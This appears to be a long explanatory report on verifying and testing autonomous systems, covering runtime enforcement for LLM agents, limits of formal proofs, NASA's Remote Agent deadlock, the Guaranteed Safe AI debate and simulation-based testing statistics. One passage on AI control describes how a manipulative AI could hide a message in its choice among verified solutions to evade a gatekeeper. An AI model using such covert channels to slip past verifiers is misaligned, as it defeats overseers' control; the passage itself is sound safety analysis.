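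After a block, Soteria also lets the agent continue with the remaining steps of its plan, which has usually passed a proof. Soteria's retail specifications require the agent to authenticate the customer before changing anything and to confirm that the order belongs to that customer, so an invented identifier should be caught early.

Dantas and colleagues describe another system, Agent-C, that makes the language model generate a compliant call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. This supports the idea that agents do better with an alternative than with a refusal alone. But neither *The Verifier Tax* nor He and colleagues tested the other's system, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the language models and how much from the guidance.

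Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for nine main claims in their review of 38 studies. They used GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from High to Very Low, where Very Low means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. They rated seven claims Very Low and two Moderate. The verifier tax was rated Very Low because it rests on one study of one kind of task, with no confidence interval for its main figures. The claim that runtime enforcement can achieve 100% conformance in closed domains received the same rating. These ratings are lenient because the reviewers started every claim at High, whereas observational studies start at Low under GRADE's guidelines.

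The review's main search ended in May 2026, too early to include Soteria or CaMeLoT. By the review's criteria, Soteria's success rates would drop two levels to Low, one because a language model played the customers in most of the tasks and one because the rates come from a single study.

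## What a proof about a plan does and does not guarantee

A proof from Dafny, UPPAAL or KeYmaera is a result about a model. It carries over to a real machine only under five conditions:

- The specification expresses what the user meant.
- The model allows everything the real system can do.
- The surroundings stay within the assumptions.
- The system carries out the same plan that the engineers checked.
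- The checking tool is correct.

When all five hold, the real system keeps the constraint. If it ever breaks the constraint, at least one condition must have failed. Writing pᵢ for the chance that condition i fails,

P(violation) ≤ P(at least one condition fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅.

The last step holds because the sum counts a trip twice when two conditions fail on it, which can only make the sum too large. Suppose the hospital robot uses more energy than its model allows on 1% of trips, meets something outside the assumptions on 0.5%, and departs from its plan on 0.2%. If the hospital has no doubts about the specification or the tool, the robot breaks a proved rule on at most 1.7% of trips, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, at least one occurs on 1.69% of trips, so the sum is only slightly too large. The true rate of violations may be much lower,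 because a failed condition often doesn't cause one.

Energy use varies from trip to trip, but a wrong formula in the specification is wrong on every trip. A 1% chance that the specification is wrong therefore gives the hospital a 1% chance of a fault that could recur every day. The same is true of a bug in the checking tool.

The proof supplies none of these chances, so the hospital has to estimate its 1% from the battery readings of real trips. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* points out that any verification result also assumes that the model reflects the design. A property that holds for a model with four components, for instance, might fail with five. Better laboratory equipment helps only up to a point because, as Brat and Jonsson note in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, a realistic testbed must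 itself be shown to be accurate. They conclude that field tests are unavoidable, and that even those only approximate a place like Mars.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

In May 1999, an AI program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It had a planner, a fault-diagnosis component, and an Executive that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once.

Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the Executive with the model checker SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe this work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. That part of the Executive manages locks. For example, a task that needs the camera to stay on locks that property so that no other task can turn the camera off. If the camera goes off anyway, a background program called the daemon has to interrupt every task that needs it on.

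The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks, and stated two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and whenever a locked property breaks, the tasks that depend on it must eventually stop. SPIN searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most about 20 seconds. The searches exposed five errors, four of which broke a requirement and one of which only wasted time. The programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

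One of them allowed the daemon to sleep through an alarm:

1. The daemon checks the locks and finds nothing wrong.
2. It tests a counter of new events. The counter has not changed, so the daemon prepares to sleep.
3. A property breaks at this moment, and the signal that should wake the daemon arrives.
4. The daemon goes to sleep, having missed the signal.

The group suggested putting the test and the wait into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

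Remote Agent took over the spacecraft on Monday 17 May 1999. By about seven the next morning, it had failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that two tasks in the code that ran the plans were each waiting for a signal from the other. One had tested its event counter and then missed a signal that arrived just before it began to wait. This was the same error as in 1997, but in a different part of the Executive. The timing that triggered it had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

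The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a patch. The mission's managers decided not to send it, because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. Remote Agent ran again on Friday with the error still in it and completed the remaining 30% of its objectives.

That weekend, the Ames group tried to find the error by model checking before anyone told them what it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a small model of those lines, and on Sunday the model checker found the deadlock. The experiment was not entirely blind, since people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues say that this narrowed the search greatly. The result is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that one would have found the error in the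 whole Executive.

The group gives two reasons why its first check did not prevent the failure. It was evaluating the technique and had neither the task nor the resources to check all of Remote Agent, and the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Even for the code the check did cover, a search that found no errors would not have been a proof, because the group had simplified the program informally and might have removed errors in doing so. A text search for other places where the Executive tested a counter and then waited would have taken very little effort.

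### Near misses in the other conditions

Remote Agent also had a problem unrelated to deadlocks. Early in 1999, its planner began to run out of time on cases that the tests had not included. One reason was that the testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The team redesigned the flight scenario to avoid the hard cases.

On the first day of the flight, the planner's search differed from the one seen on the ground. Nayak and colleagues traced this to a file of asteroid goals that differed between the spacecraft and the ground testbed, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. The resulting plan was correct, and they count the episode as a demonstration of robustness. But a proof about the plan produced on the ground might not have applied to the one that flew. Comparing the two files beforehand would have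 removed this doubt.

On Friday, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent rightly stopped the start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch turned out to be harmless, but a plan that depended on the engine's state could have passed every check against that record and still failed.

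The usual flaw in a specification is a missing requirement. The farm robot's plan passed its check, even though the 300-foot row would have run out of the field, because nobody had written down that the robot must stay inside. Leahy and colleagues expect more such gaps as autonomous systems take over decisions from people, because we rely on people to act reasonably and have little practice writing down what that means. The last condition, a correct tool, is the easiest to meet, since engineers can use a verified validator or run a second, independent checker.

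### Perception

To prove that a robot stops whenever there is a pedestrian ahead, an engineer needs a formula for "there is a pedestrian". A planning model represents this as a single fact, but there is no agreed formula that defines it in terms of camera pixels. Engineers instead train a neural network on labelled pictures, and without a formula they can't prove that the network is correct.

They can prove something weaker. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, says a key property of such networks is that two inputs that look identical to a person should get the same answer. For a given picture, this means precisely that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. But a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a coat stand in the original picture and in every slightly altered version also has this property.

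The practical solution is to divide the claim between a proof, which covers what the robot does once the detector reports a pedestrian, and tests, which measure how often the detector fails. If the hospital robot meets someone on 10% of its trips and the detector misses one person in 500, missed detections add 0.02 percentage points to the sum of failure chances per trip.

The tests have to count the people the detector misses throughout an approach, not the individual pictures in which it misses someone. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of pictures, and the robot takes ten pictures as it approaches. Whatever hides someone in the first picture, such as dark clothes in a dim corridor, is likely to hide them in the other nine as well. The detector would therefore miss the person in all ten far more often than once in 10²⁰ approaches, which would be the rate if the misses were independent.

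Luckcuck recommends using neural networks only for the tasks that need them and designing the rest of the system so that their mistakes do not spread. For example, the hospital could have the robot stop for anything its laser scanner detects within a set distance. "Something is there" is much easier to define than "a pedestrian is there", but the robot would also stop unnecessarily for objects such as coat stands.

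### How far such guarantees can reach

Some researchers hope to get this kind of guarantee for AI systems far more capable than a delivery robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. The AI's plan goes ahead only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification.

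A later essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the case for this. Testers cannot try every input or foresee every environment, so tests alone cannot give rigorous guarantees. The essay argues that developers of AI for critical uses should have to show that it meets standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

The essay also answers Andrew Dickson, whose *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such proofs will hold only for simplified and uncertain representations of the world. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took Perseverance to Mars. Formal checks covered the logic of its onboard software, but a short circuit could still have ruined the landing. Dickson adds that modellers would need detailed data on the initial state of the world, and that guarantees will at best cover short periods.

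The reply is that although every guarantee is about a model, the model only has to be a sound over-approximation, not an exact description. This means that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model in which a temperature is only known to be below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature or needing complete initial data.

The obstacle theorem of Mitsch and colleagues already contains a model like this, since it assumes only a top speed for people and nothing about where they want to go. Assuming a higher top speed is more cautious but restricts the robot more. The robot that needed 1.70 m of clear space among people walking at up to 1 m/s would need 11.60 m to allow for a sprinter at 10 m/s, so it would hardly ever move in a busy corridor.

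The dispute is therefore mostly about whether any model is both broad enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful. Biology is the most contested case, and nobody has yet built a model that would settle it. Dickson holds that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. As a shortcut, the essay proposes checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair could let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it doesn't cover substances that can do harm without infecting anyone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the biological knowledge that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

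Other objections concern the meaning of "guaranteed". Dickson understands the advocates to be promising a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so a verifier might prove, for example, that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. That limit is still a result about the model, and doesn't include the chances that the five conditions fail. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible, and adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point is fair criticism of the name, but it fails once the guarantee is stated as a conditional, because a monitor can check whether the conditions still hold.

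The essay describes the approach as suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Yet the approach is also meant for AI systems capable of manipulating people, and another comment raises the question of how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The essay proposes limiting what such an AI can communicate. If the verifier proves that a solution is both correct and the only one, the AI can only give it or refuse, so it can't hide a message in the solution. But few planning problems have only one solution. If two routes to the ward both pass, the AI could encode a message in its choice, unless the hospital adds a rule that determines which route to use. The comment also raises the reasonable question of how much economically valuable work would fit such limits.

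The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million trial of the idea, a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple directs. In August 2024, t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* described the programme's goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents safe in areas such as transport and energy, and noted that such gatekeepers were still purely hypothetical. By April 2025, nine teams had funding to develop quantitative guarantees for particular uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project uses PRISM to evaluate AI that manages business processes. Another is writing safety specifications and test problems for AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Both projects are within the scope that the essay presents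 as realistic.

In January 2026, Dalrymple told *The Guardian* that nobody can assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to make them reliable will probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that Dalrymple sees controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option. Formal checks still fit this approach, since a gatekeeper is a way to control an AI that may be unreliable, but the gatekeeper would have to be ready soon.

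### When AI writes the proofs

The work needed to write proofs is falling quickly. When *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, AI systems had gone from solving 26% of miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems for theorem provers, to 63% within a year. AI has since written the long Isabelle and Lean proofs about planning described earlier, and a proof's length is no longer much of an obstacle.

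Building a model can take much longer than verifying it. For the 1997 check of Remote Agent, building the model took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one week. Even if the verification had taken no time, the total effort would have fallen by only about 8%. Pecheur likewise found that most of the work in verifying software went into turning programs into models that a checker could handle.

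AI can help with this too. The essay expects assistants to draft parts of a model and generate surprising consequences of it for a person to judge. Dickson doubts that AI will be good enough at modelling before the dangerous systems arrive. Even if AI improves in time, nothing can check a model of the physical world the way Lean checks a proof. Lean can reject a faulty proof without any information about the hospital, but somebody has to measure whether the drive to the ward uses 14% of the battery, because that depends on the battery, the load and the floor.

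Formal proof has better prospects when the system to be modelled is itself a program. After 1997, the Ames group built a translator from Java to SPIN's language, and a tool that simplifies Java programs and uses automatic logical checks to keep the simplification sound. Tools like these can do much of the modelling, so the user mainly has to choose what to leave out. The essay cites seL4, an operating-system core with a complete formal proof, and expresses the hope that AI will make verified software common enough to remove most of the flaws that attackers exploit. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports that work, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

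When proofs are quick to run, engineers can also use more cautious models. The hospital could request separate proofs of its battery rule for energy use up to 10%, 20% and 30% above the prediction. With a starting charge of 61%, the first two would succeed and the third would fail, because the rule holds only up to about 20.6% above the prediction. Real energy use is less likely to fall outside a wider range, but engineers would need measurements to know how much less likely. They could also repeat a proof after every change to the software. A quick proof that the Deep Space 1 patch removed the deadlock would have settled one of the mission team's concerns, but it would not have shown whether the patch caused another problem.

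### Monitoring the assumptions and falling back

A proof's guarantee holds only while its conditions hold, so engineers can use a runtime monitor to detect when a condition fails. The system then takes a safe action, makes a new plan, and checks that plan before continuing.

Suppose the hospital has proved its battery rule for a start at 61% and energy use up to 20% above the prediction. On the first leg the robot uses 10 points instead of 8, an excess of 25%. It is at the pharmacy with 51% when the monitor reports this. If the excess continues, completing the trip will leave

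51 − 1.25 × (14 + 12) = 18.5%,

which breaks the rule. Driving straight back to the dock costs another 10 points and leaves 41%, so the robot goes back. The medicine arrives late. In this case the fallback protects one rule by giving up another, and the hospital has to decide in advance which one matters more.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a stricter arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simple, cautious one on standby. At each step, the system checks whether the cautious controller could still bring it to safety from at least two steps ahead. If not, the cautious controller takes over immediately. The proof has to show that the cautious controller succeeds from every state in which it might take over. It doesn't have to cover the advanced controller's behaviour over a whole mission, which is the essay's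 main answer to the complaint that guarantees cover only short periods.

The fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. Remote Agent's Executive could abandon a plan it could not carry out, put the spacecraft into a safe state and request a new plan. This did not help in the deadlock, because the code that ran the plans was stuck, and people on the ground had to notice that the engine was still on. They could switch off Remote Agent with a single command, which other software on the spacecraft could also issue. Pecheur points out that a second copy of the same program is a poor backup, since it contains the same errors. The Space Shuttle's backup software had a different design for this reason.

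Some assumptions can be found false only when the system is already relying on them. A robot that travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² stops within half a metre. If its brakes have lost half their force, it needs a full metre, and a monitor that measures braking will detect the loss only when the robot is already braking for someone. Testing the brakes at the dock before every trip detects wear, but it doesn't detect a wet floor outside the ward, which can also lengthen the stopping distance.

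A monitor also checks only what its designers specified, so any mistake in the specification carries over to the monitor. Leahy and colleagues distinguish between a system operating outside the conditions it was designed for and a system whose model of those conditions is wrong. They say existing monitoring methods are not designed to detect the second problem.

Making and checking a new plan also takes time. Before the flight, Remote Agent's team calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared procedures for people on the ground to follow if that happened. A robot in a corridor may have only seconds to make and check a new plan, and only a small computer to do it on.

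Sometimes no safe action is left. Suppose the hospital robot has used 20% more than predicted on the first two legs, as its proof allows, and leaves the ward with 34.6%. On the way back a wheel begins to drag, and the robot uses 50% more than predicted. Halfway to the dock it has 25.6%. Reaching the dock or returning to the ward would take another 9 points, leaving it with 16.6%, which breaks the battery rule. It can keep to the rule for a while by stopping where it is, but it may then block a corridor that the hospital needs for beds. No monitor can solve this during the trip, so the hospital has to prevent it by putting a charger at the ward or starting the trip with more charge.

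## Building simulation tests that find failures

Engineers can test the hospital robot in simulation by running its software on simulated sensor readings and watching what it does, without having to describe the software in logic. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) use three programs for such tests in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. A simulator moves the system under test and its surroundings forward in small time steps. A test-case generator sets the starting conditions, such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles. An oracle automatically checks the trace to determine whether the system passed. The hospital already has an oracle, because a program can evaluate the hospital's three formulas on any trace.

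### Fixed paths and reactions

The simplest simulation moves the robot along its planned path and checks whether it hits anything. This can catch a route that runs through a wall, but the robot's software makes no decisions, so the test cannot show what the robot would do if someone stepped out of a doorway. In a closed-loop test, the software receives new sensor readings at each step and chooses an action, which affects what it senses next.

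The people and vehicles around the tested vehicle can follow fixed paths or react to it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses qᵢ for the state of the tested vehicle at step i and sᵢ for the state of its surroundings. With fixed paths, the next state of the surroundings depends only on their present state, sᵢ₊₁ = π(sᵢ). If the surrounding people and vehicles react, it also depends on the state of the tested vehicle, sᵢ₊₁ = π(qᵢ, sᵢ). For example, in *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a badly parked car pulls out depending on its distance from the tested car.

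Simulated traffic can cause accidents that aren't the tested vehicle's fault, whether the other vehicles follow fixed paths or react to it. A car on a fixed path will drive into the back of a tested vehicle that has sensibly stopped. Li and colleagues cite a test method with constant-speed traffic in which the other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. In AV-Fuzzer, another method, the traffic reacts, but it was still at fault in 151 of the 192 accidents found. Li and colleagues therefore recommend situations where the tested vehicle has to give way. The other vehicles can then ignore it and obey the traffic rules, so any collision is the tested vehicle's fault.

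### From a description to a single run

A scenario usually begins as a sentence and has to end as a set of numbers. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, distinguish four levels of detail, which look like this for the hospital:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A fire door closes while the robot is on its way home |
| Abstract | The robot has left the ward and has not reached the dock when the door closes |
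| Logical | The door closes 0 to 6 minutes after the robot leaves the ward, and energy use is 0 to 5% above the plan |
| Concrete | The door closes after 1.1 minutes, and energy use is 5% above the plan |

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language of the same name that turns ranges of values into individual runs. The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the one being tested and up to 10 m to either side. Each run draws new values from these ranges, and the programmer can add conditions that every scene must meet.

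Engineers can also start from a known failure and vary one feature at a time. Fremont and colleagues did this with a picture that a car-detecting neural network had misread. They traced the error to a gap in the network's training data, and performance improved when they replaced part of that data.

Accident records are another source of scenarios. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, used GPT-4o mini to read the text and sketches of real crash reports. A template turned its output into Scenic programs, with ranges for details the reports didn't specify, such as exact speeds. They ran 2,000 variations with Autoware, an open-source autopilot, in the driving simulator CARLA, while a monitor checked for violations of 11 Californian traffic rules. The runs consistently reproduced the violations in the reports, such as crossing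 into the oncoming lane.

A Scenic program still has to specify how a situation comes about, while RoadLogic needs only a description of it. In RoadLogic's main example, car 1 starts 10 to 20 m behind car 2 in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, gets ahead, and ends 5 to 10 m in front of car 2 in the same lane. A logic solver finds a rough sequence of positions, in one-metre steps, that fits the description. A motion planner turns the sequence into paths that real cars could drive, and a monitor rejects any simulated run that does not match the description.

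Bartocci and colleagues used RoadLogic to generate 10 runs for each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched their descriptions. But the runs were very similar, because the solver tended to change only the last step of its previous answer. Choosing the starting distances and other parameters at random produced much more variety, but some runs then failed the monitor's check or timed out. The experiments show that RoadLogic can produce the situations it is asked for, but they did not test whether those situations expose faults in an autopilot.

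One run matched the description without being a proper overtaking manoeuvre. Car 1 pulled out and got ahead but never moved back. Instead, car 2 changed lanes and ended up behind it. The description had not required car 2 to stay in its lane. Test scenarios therefore need the same checks for missing constraints as the safety rules do.

### Choosing which runs to try

Suppose the fire door is 1.25 minutes' drive from the ward, and the robot learns over the hospital's network as soon as it closes. If the robot is already past the door, it carries on. Otherwise it returns to the ward and takes another corridor of the same length. The drive home uses 2 points of charge per minute, so if the door closes b minutes after the robot leaves the ward, turning back costs 4b points. With x for the extra energy use as a fraction, the robustness value of the battery rule is

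ρ = 40 − (34 + 4b)(1 + x) if b < 1.25, and ρ = 40 − 34(1 + x) otherwise.

The engineers do not know this formula. They see only the value of ρ at the end of each simulated trip.

With random sampling, testers draw b and x at random from their ranges. If every combination is equally likely, about 1 run in 108 breaks the rule, so 42 runs have only a 32% chance of including a violation. Random sampling is more useful for estimating how often a system fails, provided the draws match how often each situation occurs in practice.

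A grid spreads the runs evenly. Trying every whole minute from 0 to 6 with every whole percentage from 0 to 5 also takes 42 runs, and all of them pass. A grid is easy to explain and shows how the result changes across the ranges, but it can miss a failure that lies between its points. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of six parameters require a million runs.

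Falsification uses the results so far to choose the next run. A list of 42 passes gives no hint of where to look, but the robustness values do. The lowest is 0.10, with the door closing after one minute and energy use 5% above the plan. The engineers, or a search program, can try times on either side of it:

| Door closes after | Extra energy use | Final charge | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 min (lowest on the grid) | 5% | 20.10% | 0.10 |
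| 0.9 min | 5% | 20.52% | 0.52 |
| 1.1 min | 5% | 19.68% | **−0.32** |

The 44th run breaks the battery rule. Testing only the earliest and latest closing times would have missed this, because the worst time for the door to close is just before the robot reaches it, when ρ falls to −0.95. Starting with 61% charge would leave the robot with 20.05% even in that case. The engineers would make that change and run the search again.

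The search also succeeded partly because of a lucky step size. If it had jumped from 1.0 to 1.3 minutes, the robot would have been past the door, ρ would have risen to 4.30, and the search might have turned back. Guided search works best when small changes in the parameters cause small changes in ρ. Restarting it from several places reduces the risk of missing a failure.

Engineers can automate the search for failures. Scenic works with the tool VerifAI, which can start from a given distribution of parameters and shift it towards values that tend to cause failures. Genetic algorithms combine parameters from the most dangerous runs so far, which may produce even more dangerous ones.

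Some failures require a sequence of events, such as a door closing, a person stepping out and then a wheel slipping. Adaptive stress testing is designed for these. At every time step, a search or reinforcement-learning program chooses a disturbance. It earns a reward if the system fails and pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Among the sequences x₁, …, x_T that cause a failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

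log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_T),

where p(xₜ) is the probability of each disturbance given what has already happened. This is the most probable way for the system to fail, if the probabilities are realistic. A search guided only by ρ might instead return a failure that needs five doors to close at once.

None of these searches is guaranteed to find the worst case. They can also create situations that no driver could handle. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning controlled the other vehicles, and between 5.9% and 36.7% of the accidents could not be blamed on the tested car.

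### How much the tests cover

If a search finds no failure, the engineers need to know how much of the possible behaviour it explored. For ordinary software, a common measure of coverage is the percentage of code lines that the tests execute. This measure is much less useful for a robot, which might execute nearly all its navigation code in an empty corridor.

Li and colleagues divide test coverage for vehicles into road layouts and the movements of traffic on them. Random routes cover layouts poorly because some layouts are rare. CARLA's ten built-in maps, for instance, contain only two roundabouts. Counting failures can also be misleading. One test generator produced 330 scenarios with 52 accidents, but only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with irrelevant objects added or changed.

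Bartocci and colleagues measure how similar two runs are by dividing the number of road cells that vehicles occupied in both runs by the number they occupied in either. This is easy to calculate, but it ignores speed, so a gentle stop and an emergency stop on the same stretch of road can be scored as identical.

Manufacturers often report how many miles their cars have driven in simulation. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that this figure has "no technical value" unless manufacturers explain how simulated miles correspond to real ones. To do so, they would need evidence that the simulation covers the relevant roads, traffic and weather.

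Li and colleagues give an example of why driving without a collision is weak evidence of safety. A car merges onto a main road without looking, at the same speed as a car already on that road. If a collision is possible only within 5 m of the merging point, the two cars collide only when their distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. In most random encounters, the careless car therefore passes the test by luck.

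Simulated distance can still support an estimate of the crash rate if the simulator produces each kind of scenario as often as it occurs on real roads. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) treats driven miles as a series of scenarios drawn from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. Sifakis's objection applies to totals published without evidence that the simulated frequencies match the real ones.

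### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Engineers often save time by testing only the hardest cases and assuming the system can handle easier ones. Li and colleagues checked this assumption on eight open-source autopilots. Four (Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL) were modular, with separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four were end-to-end systems, which use neural networks to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

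In each test, the autopilot had to cross or join the path of a car that had priority, with a stationary car further ahead. Suppose the tested car needs four seconds to reach the crossing point and the other car approaches at 15 m/s. The tested car can safely go first only if the other car is at least 60 m away. The tested car also needs enough room to brake behind the stationary car. Increasing either distance makes the test easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe at the shorter distance remains safe.

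Five of the eight autopilots failed some easier cases after passing harder ones. All four end-to-end systems did so in at least one type of situation, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. Apollo was the only modular autopilot to do so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. All eight also misjudged some cases near the boundary between waiting and going. At intersections with yield signs, one end-to-end system, Transfuser, made such errors in 71.5% of the cases.

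A successful test also did not guarantee success from a later point in the same manoeuvre. When Apollo braked from 30 m/s, it needed 26 m less to stop after slowing to 27.5 m/s than when it started braking at 27.5 m/s. Seven of the eight autopilots had this kind of inconsistency in braking, and all eight had it in acceleration.

These results come from open-source software in a simulator, so they do not show that commercial robotaxis have the same faults. But they do show that developers cannot assume an autopilot that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to behave consistently, so that this assumption holds. Until then, testers should include easy cases as well as hard ones.

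### Unfamiliar situations

Many driving systems also learn from the same simulated situations that later appear in their tests, so they may pass by memorising them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark, built in the CARLA simulator, that measures this memorisation with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard scenario and the other changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

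The researchers tested seven learned driving models three times each. On the unfamiliar routes, the average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from about 63% to 48%. The seven models' relative declines averaged 22.8%. SimLingo, a model that combines vision and language, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative decline of 30.6%.

Some failures show what the models had learned. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor perception cannot explain its failures. It scored 100 when driving around roadworks, but 0 after the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. The four strongest models all failed when a wall blocked the road. Most of these walls carried a photograph of a road, and several models treated the photograph as somewhere to drive. One of the four, TransFuser++, failed even though it also had a laser scanner,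 which measures distance and should detect a wall regardless of the picture on it.

A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes after the researchers extended it to handle the new scenarios, so impossible tests do not explain the result. SimLingo's rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% when stickers or snow partly covered the signs, but this failure was less serious than it looked. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, and CARLA's automatic check penalised it. Engineers should therefore look at a sample of failed runs before deciding what to repair.

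### What a test can reach that a proof often cannot

Li and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to verify a whole autopilot from a model, because the vehicle's surroundings are too complex and its neural networks are black boxes. A closed-loop test avoids this problem by running the actual code. Their tests of Apollo, Autoware and the CARLA and LGSVL autopilots exposed accidents, traffic violations and failures of the software itself. A proof about a planning model would miss program crashes, since the model usually assumes the program keeps running.

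Tests of the whole system also show how its components work together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe a typical autopilot as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. Modules that pass their own tests can still fail when they work together. In one Fail2Drive run, TransFuser++ would have passed a test of its detector alone, because it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road. But it planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

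A simulation test has to include the parts of the system that engineers want to check. If the simulator gives the hospital robot everyone's exact position, the test skips the camera and the neural network that interprets its pictures. Testing perception requires simulated images or laser readings, which take more computing power to produce and may differ from real ones.

A test can run the real code and still miss a fault. Ground tests never produced the timing that caused Remote Agent's deadlock, so the hospital's simulator should also vary when messages arrive. For example, it could delay the fire door's signal until the robot's software is busy choosing a route.

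## How many simulated runs are enough

Suppose the hospital simulates 299 deliveries, choosing them at random from the trips its robot will make, and all of them pass. The robot may still fail on some trips, and the hospital wants to know how high the failure rate could be.

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

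(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 10% of trips | 29 |
| Fewer than 1% | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Fewer than one in a million | about 3 million |

A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The engineers have to choose this number in advance. If they add runs only when the first 299 contain a failure, they give the robot a second chance to pass, and their confidence is less than 95%.

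The 95% means that a robot that fails on 1% of trips or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 runs. The probability that this particular robot has such a fault also depends on what the engineers knew before testing. Suppose the only possible fault would make 1% of trips fail. Engineers who thought this fault 10% likely should consider it 0.5% likely after 299 clean runs, but engineers who thought it 90% likely should still consider it 31% likely. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, recommends treating road mileage this way, as an addition to whatever claims the developers could already support.

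The hospital's original plan breaks the battery rule whenever one of its three legs is blocked, which happens on 5.9% of trips. Twenty simulated runs miss the problem about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰), and 50 runs find it about 95% of the time. The improved plan, which starts with 64% charge, fails on only 0.12% of trips. Fifty runs would find a failure only 6% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would take about 2,530 runs.

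If the simulator contains no blockages, no number of runs will reveal the problem, because the robot returns with 26% every time. A million clean runs would support a failure rate below three in a million, but only for a hospital whose corridors are always clear.

### What the bound assumes

The simulated trips must come from the same distribution as the trips the robot will make. Suppose the robot fails on 5% of night trips and never during the day. If half its trips are at night, it fails on 2.5% of all trips. But if only a tenth of the simulated trips are at night, the failure rate in simulation is 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that all 299 runs pass.

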